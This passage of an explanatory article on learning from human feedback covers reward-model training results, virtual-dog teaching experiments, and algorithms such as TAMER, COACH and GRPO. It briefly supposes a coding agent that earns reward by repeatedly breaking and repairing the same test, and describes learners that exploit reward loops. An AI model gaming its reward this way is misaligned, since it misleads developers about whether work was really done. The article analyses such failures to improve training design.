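which measures how much more likely the policy has become to give an answer than it was at the start, with $\beta$ controlling how closely it stays to that starting point. Any of the comparison losses can then train the policy directly. The other policies learned from a reward model through reinforcement learning, with one of two algorithms, PPO or REINFORCE. In the table, Arena Hard and AlpacaEval 2 both use an older GPT-4 model as the judge, and the AlpacaEval scores include a correction for length.

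| Training method | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 55.7 | 38.1 |
| DPO, plain loss | 52.8 | 40.4 |
| DPO, margin loss | 52.6 | 41.1 |
| DPO, scaled loss | 52.9 | 41.0 |
| DPO, plain loss, pairs made from ratings | 47.7 | 32.6 |
| PPO, older reward model | 49.3 | 38.2 |
| PPO, best reward model | 58.6 | 43.8 |
| REINFORCE, best reward model | 85.0 | 57.6 |

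The choice of loss made no measurable difference among the three DPO policies trained on direct comparisons. Their Arena Hard scores are within 0.3 points of each other, and the margin of uncertainty is about 3 points. Wang and colleagues say the scaled version performs best, but the differences are too small to show that. The source of the comparisons mattered more, since policies trained on direct comparisons did clearly better than one trained on pairs made by subtracting ratings.

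The two PPO rows are the best evidence that a more accurate reward model helps. The older reward model scored 88.8 on RewardBench and the newer one 94.1, and the policy trained with the newer one scored 9.3 points higher on Arena Hard. However, the two reward models differ in base model and training data as well as loss, and only the newer one's policy benefited from a second round of training.

The last two rows use the same reward model but are 26.4 points apart. Wang and colleagues suggest that PPO did worse because it relies on a second network to estimate the policy's expected reward, and that network's errors can bias the training. Their version of REINFORCE drew four answers to each prompt and compared each one with the average of the other three. The model trained this way also wrote longer answers, averaging about 2,200 characters compared with 1,729 for the starting model, which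 may have helped on Arena Hard. Its large gain on the length-corrected AlpacaEval suggests that length doesn't explain all of the improvement.

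## How people give feedback when they teach

A reward model treats a rating as a measurement of the output, but people who are teaching may mean it as encouragement to continue. A parent who praises a child for getting halfway through tying a shoelace means "carry on", not that a half-tied shoelace is worth much, and the child will probably take it that way.

Several experiments have tested how people use praise and punishment by asking them to train simulated animals. The experiments are outdated as AI research, since they date from 2015 to 2020 and the learners were tiny programs. But they mainly studied the human teachers, whose habits have probably changed much less.

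### Incentives and messages

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares two accounts of how teachers use reward. In the first, the teacher uses reward as an incentive and expects the learner to collect as much of it as possible. In the second, the teacher uses reward as a message that the last action was right and expects the learner to work out the task from a series of such messages.

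For a single action, such as pressing a lever once, both accounts predict the same feedback. Their predictions can differ when the task takes several steps, because a learner that maximises reward also takes possible later rewards into account.

Suppose a dog is three steps from the house. Its owner gives it 1 for each step forward and 0 for each step back. The dog values a reward one step later at 0.9 times its present worth, which is a discount of 0.9. Walking straight home is worth

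$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.$$

Stepping forward and back forever is worth

$$1 + 0 + 0.9^2 + 0 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} = 5.26.$$

So the dog never goes in. This is a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain in reward.

The owner can remove the gain by punishing the step back. If the punishment is $c$, one trip round the loop is worth $1 - 0.9c$, which is positive until $c$ reaches 1.11. But a smaller punishment is enough to get the dog home. On the last tile before the house, going in is worth 1. Stepping back once and then walking home is worth $-c + 0.9 + 0.81$, or $1.71 - c$, so going in is better once $c$ exceeds 0.71. When $c$ is between 0.71 and 1.11, a trip round the loop still has positive value, but the dog does better by going in.

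A larger reward for the final step would also work. Without a punishment for stepping back, that reward would have to be more than 4.74, nearly five times the reward for each of the other steps. Few people would guess that the difference has to be so large.

A learner that reads feedback as a message doesn't have this problem. Ho and colleagues' version starts with a range of possible target behaviours and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

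$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_t p(f_t \mid s_t, a_t, \pi^*).$$

Here $\pi^*$ is one behaviour the teacher might want, and $f_t$ is the feedback on action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. On a feedback scale from −1 to 1, the learner gives feedback $f$ a likelihood of $1/(1 + e^{-2f})$ if the action was right and $1/(1 + e^{2f})$ if it was wrong. If the learner is undecided between two actions and one of them receives feedback of 0.5, its belief that this action is right rises to 0.73. A second 0.5 for the same action raises it to 0.88. Feedback of 0 leaves the belief unchanged. The learner isn't trying to accumulate praise, so it has no reason to repeat an action just to be praised again.

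In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that feedback between people usually works better as a message than as an incentive. If a girl shares her toys only to earn her father's praise, she has no reason to share when he leaves the room. If she takes the praise as information that sharing is worthwhile, she can keep sharing without it. Teaching with incentives is also harder, because the teacher has to foresee where a learner could go back and repeat steps to collect more rewards, and punish enough backward steps to prevent this.

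Reinforcement learning normally trains a policy to maximize reward, much as a dog learns to earn treats, and the gradient update does not depend on what the rater meant by the score. A teaching style that suits a child, who can consider what the teacher means, can therefore teach a policy the wrong behavior, even if the teacher's feedback is sensible at every step.

### What people did with virtual dogs

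Ho and colleagues tested which kind of feedback people give by having them teach a dog to cross a garden laid out as a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog started in the bottom-left corner and had to reach a house in the top-right corner. The correct route, up the left side and along the top, took four steps and avoided the other four tiles, which were flower beds. After every step, the participant gave feedback on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (1).

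In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 isolated steps, each by a different dog, covering every possible move. Feedback from 36 of the participants contained a positive reward cycle. Ho and colleagues also asked which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would prefer to nothing, and they counted a loop through the flower beds only if the participant's own answers implied that the dog would prefer it to nothing. One six-step loop, up and along the path and back through the flowers, earned the dog an average total of 1.20.

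This is strong evidence against the incentive account but weaker evidence for the message account. Only 15 people clearly followed the expected pattern of rewarding right moves and punishing wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, perhaps because they wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before showing it where to go. The other eight fell into smaller groups. In an earlier report on the same experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues grouped the participants slightly differently and found only one whose feedback looked like a scheme of incentives.

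The scale mixed shocks and treats, which sound like incentives, with scolding and praise, which sound like messages, and this might have affected the result. So Ho and colleagues ran the experiment again with 80 people. Half used a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half used a purely verbal one. Positive reward cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of the 40 with the verbal one.

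Teachers might still stop giving these loops a positive total as training goes on. Ho and colleagues tested this by having 37 people train one dog over eight "game days". The researchers programmed the dog's improvement in advance, though participants thought they were causing it. The dog behaved perfectly on days six and seven, then walked the six-step loop on day eight. Participants still gave that loop an average total of 0.67. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog had seven perfect days before it walked the loop on day 12. The average total was then 0.19, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Participants were still giving about 0.43 for correct steps on the way to the house, so a shorter loop along the path could still have had a positive total if they did little to punish steps back.

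### Whether teachers adapt when the learner exploits them

In the third set of experiments, the learners actually learned from the feedback. Ho and colleagues ran three studies with 180 people each. Every participant trained one of six learning algorithms for ten game days of up to ten steps each. Four of the algorithms maximised reward, and two treated feedback as messages.

In simulations, a teacher could train all six learners by giving a large reward for reaching the house and punishing steps into the flowers or back along the path. A simulated teacher who rewarded each correct step succeeded mainly with the two learners that read messages.

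People got much the same results as the second simulated teacher. They taught all the learners to stay on the path, but they had much more success teaching the whole task to the learners that read messages. Many of the reward-maximising dogs walked up and down the path collecting praise and didn't enter the house. The algorithms that could plan ahead were harder to train than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at maximising reward and so better at finding this loop.

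The broad result was the same when the dogs stopped making random exploratory moves, and also when the learner was a simulated four-year-old boy, Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

Teachers could have broken the loop by cutting the rewards for the early steps, but they didn't cut them any more for reward-maximising learners than for the others. In the first of the three studies, they gave slightly larger rewards to the algorithms that planned ahead. In the second, they tended to give reward-maximising dogs more for steps nearer the house.

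This failure to adapt also helps answer an objection to the earlier experiments. Participants might have thought it safe to reward each step because they assumed the dog wanted to get home or disliked needless walking, and so would not keep looping. That assumption is harder to maintain while watching the dog pace up and down. However, participants had at most 100 steps to notice the problem, and nobody told them how the dog learned. People with instructions or more practice might do better, although Ho and colleagues report that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create positive reward cycles by mistake.

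### How the learner's record changes the feedback

The experiments above mostly concern how much reward a correct step gets. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found with another virtual dog that the learner's earlier behaviour can also change whether people reward or punish a step.

Participants had to train the dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They were told that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and they saw examples of each. The bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, the alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the detour. The table shows the feedback on the first step of that round, on a scale from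 −50 to 50.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward a step if it was an improvement for the dog they were training and to punish the same step otherwise. Feedback on an action is called policy-dependent when it varies like this with how the learner has been behaving. Earlier methods such as TAMER assumed that feedback didn't vary in this way, and MacGlashan and colleagues designed an alternative, COACH, that allows for it.

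Feedback for both the alright dog and the good dog was significantly below zero. A direct comparison found no significant difference between the two, so the 7.5-point gap doesn't show that people treated the alright dog more harshly. Individual responses varied widely, with standard deviations of 24.6 and 20.7. Only the group with the bad dog differed from the others.

The −18.3 also fits poorly with the idea that feedback measures only how an action compares with the learner's usual behaviour. The alright dog did what it had done in both earlier rounds, so on that view it should have received about zero. People may have been judging the step partly against the best route, or they may have lost patience with a dog that wasn't improving.

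MacGlashan and colleagues don't state how many people took part, and their design can't separate the effect of a dog's behaviour from the effect of calling it good or bad. In either case, what people believed about the learner affected whether their feedback was positive or negative. A reward model whose only input is the step can't represent this difference. If it learned by regression from equal numbers of responses from each group, it would predict the average, (9.8 − 18.3 − 10.8) / 3, or −6.4, and so discourage a step that people wanted to encourage in the bad dog.

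### Why rewards shrink over a session

Teachers also tend to taper their feedback as training goes on. In Ho and colleagues' eight-day experiment, the reward for a correct step on the way to the house fell by about 0.03 a day and was still about 0.65 on the last day. In the longer version, it fell by about 0.05 a day. MacGlashan and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which trainers tapered their feedback.

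Teachers may praise less over time because they get tired, or because they are satisfied with the learner and see less need to praise what it already does well. Ho and colleagues (2015) add that some teachers may be trying to wean a dog off rewards. A developer would want to correct for fatigue, but satisfaction carries information about how well the policy is doing.

The virtual-dog study suggests that fatigue isn't the only reason feedback changes. Every group had watched two rounds of training, yet some people mostly rewarded the next step and others mostly punished it. But the experiment tested only one step after a short session, so it doesn't show why feedback tapers off over a long one.

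Ho and colleagues' results don't settle the question either. In the eight-day experiment and its longer version, participants gave rewards with a slider that started at zero, so a tired person who dragged it less far would have given smaller rewards. In the later experiments, they chose from five buttons, which all take the same effort, and the rewards still fell. They fell by about 0.01 a day in two of the studies and 0.03 a day in the third.

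The rate at which rewards fell also did not clearly differ between kinds of learner, even though some learned the whole task and others kept pacing up and down. This seems to count against satisfaction as the explanation, but the figures cover only the steps along the path, which every kind of learner came to do fairly well. Teachers may have been satisfied with those steps even when they were unhappy with the dog's overall performance.

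A better test would let the dog get worse again late in the session. A tired teacher would keep giving weak feedback, while one who had eased off because they were satisfied would respond strongly again. Ho and colleagues' longer experiment ended with a day like this, but their analysis of the rewards doesn't include that day.

### What people assume about a learner

How well people teach different learners may also show what they expect a learner to be like. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared people with an ideal teacher that knows exactly how the learner works (*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*).

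Each participant trained three dogs, with 40 steps for each. The dog started next to a door at the right-hand end of a row of four tiles, and the participant had to teach it to walk right from every tile. If the dog went straight to the door, it would never visit the other tiles, so the best strategy was to send it left first and then teach it to come back. Participants could see the dog's current preferences on the screen.

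Chuang and colleagues proved that an ideal teacher could train all the learners they used equally fast, taking 11 steps on average in this task. They reasoned that if people did better with one learner than another, that learner must be closer to what people expect. The table gives success rates for the 749 people in the analysis. Those with a preview could see how each slider position would change the dog's preferences before choosing one.

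| How the learner used feedback | With preview | Without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Maximised reward, discount 0 | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Maximised reward, discount 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| Maximised reward, discount 0.45 | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| Maximised reward, discount 0.9 | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Read messages, added up the feedback | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Read messages, averaged the feedback | 26.7% | 26.3% |

People did best with a learner that ignored future rewards, which has no incentive to go in loops. Successful training took 21 to 25 steps on average. The preview made successful training a little faster but had no clear effect on the success rate. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people assume a learner will respond to immediate feedback in a predictable way.

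The low success rates for learners that read messages complicate Ho and colleagues' findings, since people had trained such learners easily in the garden. The learner that averaged its feedback and the most successful learner both ignored future rewards, and the difference between them was how quickly new feedback replaced old. The reward-maximising learners gave the latest feedback a weight of 0.9.

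Suppose a teacher gives a dog two treats worth 1 each for walking left, then punishes the same move with −1. The fast learner's value for walking left goes from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to −0.80, so a single punishment reverses the earlier lesson. The averaging learner's value goes from 1 to 1 and then to 0.33, so it still favors left and would need two more punishments of −1 to fall below zero. In the garden, the right move from each tile never changed, whereas here the teacher had to reverse an earlier lesson. That difference probably explains at least part of the conflict between the two studies.

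The example also exposes a weakness in the reasoning about assumptions. In Chuang and colleagues' proof, the ideal teacher can give a reward of any size and so can undo old lessons in one step, but participants' rewards had to stay between −1 and 1. Some learners may therefore have been harder to train within those limits, or more easily set back by mistakes, whatever people assumed about them. The success rates are good evidence of which learners people can train in this task, but weaker evidence of what people believe about them.

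Participants changed their feedback as training went on. Chuang and colleagues shuffled the order of the feedback each person had given for each move and used it to train 1,000 simulated dogs per participant. None of the dogs learned the task. People can evidently adapt their feedback when the task calls for it and they can see the learner's preferences on the screen, even though the teachers in the garden hadn't adapted to the loops.

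### From virtual dogs to paid raters

People training a virtual dog watched one learner react to them, and in most of Ho and colleagues' longer experiments they expected a bonus if the dog performed well on its own. Someone who rates finished texts for a living usually has written guidelines, may see answers from several models in random order, and never sees a model respond to the score. The rater therefore has less reason to use scores to send messages and less chance to form a view of how the model has been behaving.

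Positive reward cycles can't arise when a chatbot writes one answer and gets one score, because the whole answer is a single action and there is no earlier position to return to. For the same reason, researchers can't tell from such scores whether a rater means them as incentives or as messages.

They can arise when a system acts over many steps and earns credit for each. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point whenever it turns a failing test into a passing one and loses nothing when it breaks a test. It can then keep earning points by breaking and repairing the same test, as the dog could by walking up and down the path. Taking a point away for each broken test would prevent this, much as Wu and colleagues' toxicity rule stopped extra sentences from adding reward.

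Policy-dependent feedback is a more plausible problem for ordinary ratings. If a rater sees batches from a model that keeps improving, a mediocre answer may earn a 4 early on, when it is better than the rater expects, and a 2 later. Comparisons should be less vulnerable to this, as they are to drift in severity. The strength of a preference could still change, for example if a rater who has become used to good answers starts choosing "much better" for smaller differences.

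None of these experiments tested raters of finished texts, so the size of the effect on them is uncertain. A developer could measure it by having two groups rate the same answers, one after a run of poor answers and the other after a run of good ones. The developer could also tell half of each group that all the answers come from one model in training, and the other half that they come from unrelated models. If the earlier answers shift scores only among raters who think they are following one model, beliefs about the learner are affecting the scores. If they shift everyone's scores equally, the raters are probably just comparing each answer with the ones they recently read.

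## How a learning algorithm should read human feedback

If people reward improvement, the same action can earn praise early in training and criticism later. Whether that helps or misleads a learner depends on how its training algorithm interprets the feedback. An algorithm can treat a "+1" as a reward to add up, as an estimate of how good the action is, or as evidence that the action was correct or that it was better than the learner's usual behaviour.

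Researchers compared these methods between about 2009 and 2021, mostly on robots and simple games. The last method uses nearly the same arithmetic as much of today's language-model training.

### Four ways to use the same +1

Suppose a trainer has often praised a robot for stopping at a doorway, and the robot now stores a value of 3 for stopping there. It stops again, and the trainer presses "+1" once.

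If the robot treats feedback as a reward to add up, it estimates the total reward that will follow each action. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, give the rule for Q-learning, a standard algorithm of this kind:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[f + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big].$$

Here $f$ is the feedback, $s'$ is the next situation, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\gamma$ at 0.9, the value of stopping falls from 3 to 2 if no reward can follow, but rises to 3.35 if the next situation is worth 3. The method works if the right behaviour earns the largest total reward, so the teacher must avoid creating positive reward cycles, which are loops of actions the learner can repeat to keep gaining reward. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making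 Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2011 project that trained a controller for a prosthetic arm this way. The controller learned useful behaviour from consistent feedback and did worse with inconsistent feedback.

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) instead learns to predict the teacher's feedback on each action. In its simplest form, the prediction $\hat{H}$ moves part of the way towards each new piece of feedback:

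$$\hat{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \hat{H}(s,a) + \alpha\big[f - \hat{H}(s,a)\big].$$

The robot then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't add up future feedback, because TAMER's designers assume that the teacher has already considered the consequences. They also assume that an action deserves the same feedback however the learner has been behaving. In the example, the prediction falls from 3 to 2.

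Policy Shaping, also known as Advise, treats feedback as evidence. If the teacher has called an action right $\Delta$ more times than wrong, and each judgement is correct with probability $C$, the probability that the action is right is

$$P = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

With $C$ at 0.8 and $\Delta$ at 3, this probability is 0.985, and one more "+1" raises it to 0.996. The learner can multiply these probabilities by those from an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and rescale the results so they add up to 1. The formula assumes that the teacher's mistakes are independent and that the right action stays the same.

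SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) also treats feedback as evidence. It uses Bayes' rule, like the message-reading learners in the virtual-dog experiments, but also accounts for how often a teacher stays silent. Suppose a teacher stays silent after 10% of right actions and 60% of wrong ones. If the learner initially considers an action equally likely to be right or wrong, silence lowers the probability that it was right from 0.5 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or about 0.14.

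COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which MacGlashan and colleagues designed for policy-dependent feedback, treats feedback as an advantage. It changes the policy directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

$\theta$ is the set of the policy's adjustable numbers, and the gradient is the direction to change them that makes the last action more likely. So positive feedback always strengthens the action, and zero feedback changes nothing. If the robot's preferences are 3 for stopping and 0 for its only alternative, it stops with probability 0.953, and a "+1" raises this to 0.955.

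The table compares the effects of a "+1" and of silence that the algorithm counts as 0. The Q-learning row is for the case where no reward can follow.

| Method | Number for stopping | After +1 | After 0 | Assumption about the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Value of 3 | 2 | 1.5 | The right behaviour earns the largest total |
| TAMER | Prediction of 3 | 2 | 1.5 | An action always deserves the same feedback |
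| Policy Shaping | Probability of 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.985 | Judgements are usually right, with independent errors |
| COACH | Probability of 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.953 | Feedback compares the action with current behaviour |

A single "+1" can thus lower the robot's estimate of an action under two of the four methods, because it is less than the value the robot has learned to predict. This matters because people give less feedback as training proceeds, as Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) note of several TAMER studies in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. An algorithm that counts the later silences as zeros will gradually unlearn behavior that the teacher thinks it has already learned.

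### Why an advantage resembles human praise

The advantage of an action is its value minus the average value of what the policy does now:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a').$$

Suppose three actions have values of 0, 1 and 2, and these values stay fixed while the policy changes.

| Current behaviour | Average value | Advantage of the worst action | Advantage of the middle action | Advantage of the best action |
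|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the worst action | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Takes each action equally often | 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Takes the middle and best actions equally often | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Always takes the best action | 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The middle action's advantage falls from +1 to −1 as the policy improves, so a teacher who gives feedback in proportion to advantage would reward it as a first step and later punish it as a lapse. The best action's advantage falls to zero once the policy has adopted it, so the teacher's praise for it would fade. The teacher would also respond more strongly to large improvements than to small ones. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that behaviour analysts recommend all three habits to animal trainers.

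Ordinary people seem to partly share these habits, since they could praise or scold a virtual dog for the same detour depending on how it had behaved before. Li and colleagues also describe an experiment by Knox and colleagues in which the learner deliberately behaved worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed down. Trainers responded with more feedback, which suggests that tiredness wasn't the only reason they had slowed down.

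But people don't follow the formula closely. In one study, people scolded a virtual dog for repeating its usual detour, and in another, they kept giving sizeable rewards to a dog that had already mastered the task. Human feedback moves in the direction the advantage predicts, but its size is often wrong.

COACH can tolerate some of these errors. MacGlashan and colleagues show that it still follows the right gradient if the average feedback on each action equals the action's value minus any amount $v(s)$ that is the same for every action in that situation. Being equally harsh about everything the robot might do at the doorway therefore doesn't change the average update, but being harsh only about stopping does. Even with ideal feedback, the method guarantees only a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. To give exact advantages, a teacher would also need to know the policy's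 probabilities, which a real teacher has to guess from what the learner does.

### Tests with simulated teachers

MacGlashan and colleagues tested Q-learning, TAMER and COACH on an eight-by-five grid. The learner had to get from one corner to an adjacent one without crossing the six cells directly between them. A program gave one of three kinds of feedback, and they ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

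| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 for the goal, −1 for a forbidden cell, otherwise 0 | Learned the task | Could fail to learn | Did poorly |
| The same, plus 1 for each correct step | Did poorly because of positive reward cycles | Did slightly better than COACH | Did well |
| The advantage of each step | Mostly did poorly, with 14% of runs still failing after 100 attempts | Very poor at first, with 29% of runs never improving | Did best |

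Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback its designers had assumed. The experiment can't show which algorithm suits people, because that depends on which kind of feedback people give. The simulated TAMER was also unusual in adding each piece of feedback to a running total instead of moving a prediction towards it. A weak "+1" could never lower that total, so TAMER's failures in the last row must have another cause.

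COACH failed in the first row because the learner got nothing for most steps and COACH applied the final +5 only to the last one. When the researchers added an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions that lets feedback reach earlier steps, COACH learned reasonable behaviour, though more slowly than Q-learning. With a trace setting of $\lambda = 0.9$, feedback reaches the previous step at 0.9 strength, the one before at 0.81, and so on.

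The trace has a cost that MacGlashan and colleagues don't discuss. Adding up the updates over a session, the credit for an action at time $t$ is

$$f_{t+1} + \lambda f_{t+2} + \lambda^2 f_{t+3} + \dots,$$

which is a total of later feedback with a discount of $\lambda$. That is the quantity a reward-maximising learner tries to increase. If a teacher praises every step forward and ignores steps back, a long trace gives the steps back a share of the praise that follows them. COACH can then learn to walk up and down collecting praise, just as the reward-maximising virtual dogs did, unless the teacher notices and punishes it.

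### The TurtleBot study

MacGlashan and colleagues also tested COACH and TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. One of the researchers used a game controller to give feedback of −1, +1 or +4 while the robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. To allow for human reaction time, COACH applied the feedback to what the robot was doing about 0.2 seconds earlier.

COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including the time spent checking the result:

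- following a ball
- approaching a distant ball but backing away from a near one
- backing away from a near ball and turning away from a distant one
- going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder
- going to the cylinder

TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the last two, which the trainer taught by combining simpler ones. For the last, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave feedback of +4.

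That last failure has little to do with how TAMER interprets feedback, because TAMER had no way to reward as long a sequence of actions as COACH could. For +4 feedback, COACH used a very long trace, with $\lambda = 0.9999$, so actions from a minute earlier still received about 84% of the credit. For ordinary feedback, the credit halved in under half a second.

TAMER's other problem came from its prediction rule. The researchers first gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still near the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded this once, and the robot drove forward. Suppose the rapid rewards had raised the prediction for staying to 5, and the prediction for moving was 3. With a step size of 0.6, a single reward of 1 lowers the prediction for staying to 5 − 0.6 × (5 − 1) = 2.6, which is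 below the prediction for moving. Under COACH, any positive feedback would have strengthened staying.

The researchers built this case to expose the weakness, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises. It could be common, since people do taper their praise. But the study had a single trainer, who knew how COACH worked and taught in the way it assumes. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, add that it is still unclear how COACH performs against other versions of TAMER.

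### Deep COACH and the case for TAMER

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, gave COACH a neural network and trained this version, Deep COACH, on images from the game Minecraft. One task was to reach a gold block in the middle of a room, and the other was to keep walking clockwise around the walls. Two of the researchers did the training. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 pieces of feedback.

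Deep TAMER, a neural version of TAMER, also learned to reach the block consistently but needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour began to change. In the second task it went round more slowly, with frequent stops. The original COACH, with a simpler policy, did badly at both tasks. These results come from five runs of the first task and three of the second, all with expert trainers. Arumugam and colleagues say they didn't set out to show that most users would succeed.

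Deep COACH also departs from the idea behind COACH. It stores recent stretches of behaviour and trains on them repeatedly to get more from each piece of feedback. A correction adjusts for how much more or less likely each stored action has since become, but the stored feedback keeps its original sign. If a trainer once gave +1 to the middle action in the earlier example, the algorithm may keep replaying that +1 after the action's advantage has fallen to −1. This may do little harm in 15-minute sessions, but old praise could become badly out of date over months of training.

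The best evidence for TAMER comes from Atari Bowling. Poole and Lee report that Deep TAMER beat human experts within 15 minutes of training by people, and Zhang and colleagues note that the trained learners outperformed their trainers. A fixed prediction of human feedback can therefore work well, at least when what counts as a good action doesn't change much during training. However, Deep TAMER did well when its designers assumed that feedback could arrive at any time from 0.28 to 4 seconds after an action, but much worse with another assumption about the delay.

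Knox and Stone tried to improve TAMER by having it add up its predicted feedback over future steps. According to Poole and Lee, the learner adapted better when a maze's layout changed, but it also began to exploit the teachers' tendency to give more praise than punishment. Knox and Stone solved this by treating the task as continuous, so that reaching the goal no longer ended the praise. As with the virtual dogs that planned ahead, a more capable planner needed a more carefully defined task.

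None of the four methods suits every teacher. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which some people mainly rewarded right actions, others mainly punished wrong ones, and some gave little feedback. They also describe a study in which researchers told some trainers that silence would count as approval and others that it would count as disapproval. The learner did well only when its interpretation of silence matched the instructions. A developer who writes the raters' guidelines can therefore decide what a score means and choose the algorithm to match, instead of guessing afterwards what the raters meant.

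### Relative scores in language-model training

Ratings of text are usually absolute, so a 3 out of 5 describes the answer itself, not how it compares with the model's other answers. A training algorithm can make the rating relative by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the score the model usually gets for that prompt.

Suppose a policy gives answers A and B equally often, and they score 5 and 3. As in the first section, one adjustable number sets the odds of A against B. The gradient for a single sampled answer is 0.5 times the score if the answer is A, and −0.5 times the score if it is B. The table shows the result with and without a baseline of 4.

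| Sampled answer | Gradient without a baseline | Gradient with a baseline of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A, score 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B, score 3 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without a baseline, sampling B makes B more likely because its score is positive. Averaging over many samples corrects this mistake, but slowly. With the baseline, sampling either A or B moves the policy towards A. The baseline doesn't change the average update, for the same reason that COACH still works with a teacher who is equally harsh about every action.

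In GRPO, the baseline is the group's average score. Suppose one answer in a group of four always scores 3.

| Scores in the group | Average | 3 minus the average | GRPO advantage of the 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 3 | 1.5 | +1.5 | +1.73 |
| 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | −1 | −1.41 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm reinforces an answer while most others in the group are worse and discourages it once most are better. When all the answers score the same, it does neither. It therefore reinforces improvement and gradually reduces that reinforcement, even if the rater's standard stays the same. If the rater or reward model becomes stricter and takes a point off every answer in the group, the advantages stay the same, provided no score hits the bottom of the scale.

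One limit to the likeness with a human teacher is that a baseline can't repair a misleading reward model. If raters praised mediocre answers because they were better than earlier ones, the reward model may still score those answers too highly. Subtracting the group's average removes an error that affects every answer equally, but not one that favours a particular kind of answer.

Scoring answers against their group average also sets no minimum standard. If four answers about a drug dose are all dangerous and score 0, 0, 0 and 1, training strongly reinforces the last one, though a human teacher might reject all four. Like a plain comparison, this method needs a separate check on whether the best answer is good enough.

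GRPO also loses information about the size of an improvement. If a group has two answers, with scores of 4.0 and 4.1, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1 and 1, the same as for scores of 1 and 5. A teacher who gives stronger feedback for larger improvements would treat these two cases very differently, and so would COACH's formula.

Finally, comparing answers within a group doesn't prevent reward hacking. If a coding agent earns points by repeatedly breaking and repairing a test, the run with the most repairs will score above the group's average, so training will reinforce the exploit. Subtracting the average makes feedback relative to what the policy does now, but it doesn't correct a reward that differs from what the designer wanted.

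### What a human pupil can do with the same feedback

A gradient update uses only a grade and the answer that received it. A pupil who gets a 3 for an essay can also ask what the teacher meant by it. Perhaps the argument was good but the ending was weak, or the teacher is always strict, or the 3 is generous encouragement after a run of 2s.

Designers can build some of this inference into an algorithm, as SABL does, but then they need to specify the possible intentions. The virtual-dog garden had eight tiles besides the house. Even if the dog always makes the same move from a given tile, the teacher could have any of 2,592 behaviours in mind. Nobody could list every way that a rater might want a chatbot to write.

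Without such inference, training strengthens whatever tends to accompany a good score. Suppose raters give +1 to clear answers and −1 to unclear ones, and the policy produces equal numbers of each. If 80% of the clear answers contain a bulleted list, compared with 40% of the unclear ones, the average push towards using lists is

$$0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.6) - 0.5 \times (0.4 - 0.6) = 0.2,$$

where 0.6 is the overall share of answers with lists. Lists become more common even if no rater cares about them. The push would average out to zero if lists were equally common in both groups, though any single clear answer with a list would still get a push towards both qualities.

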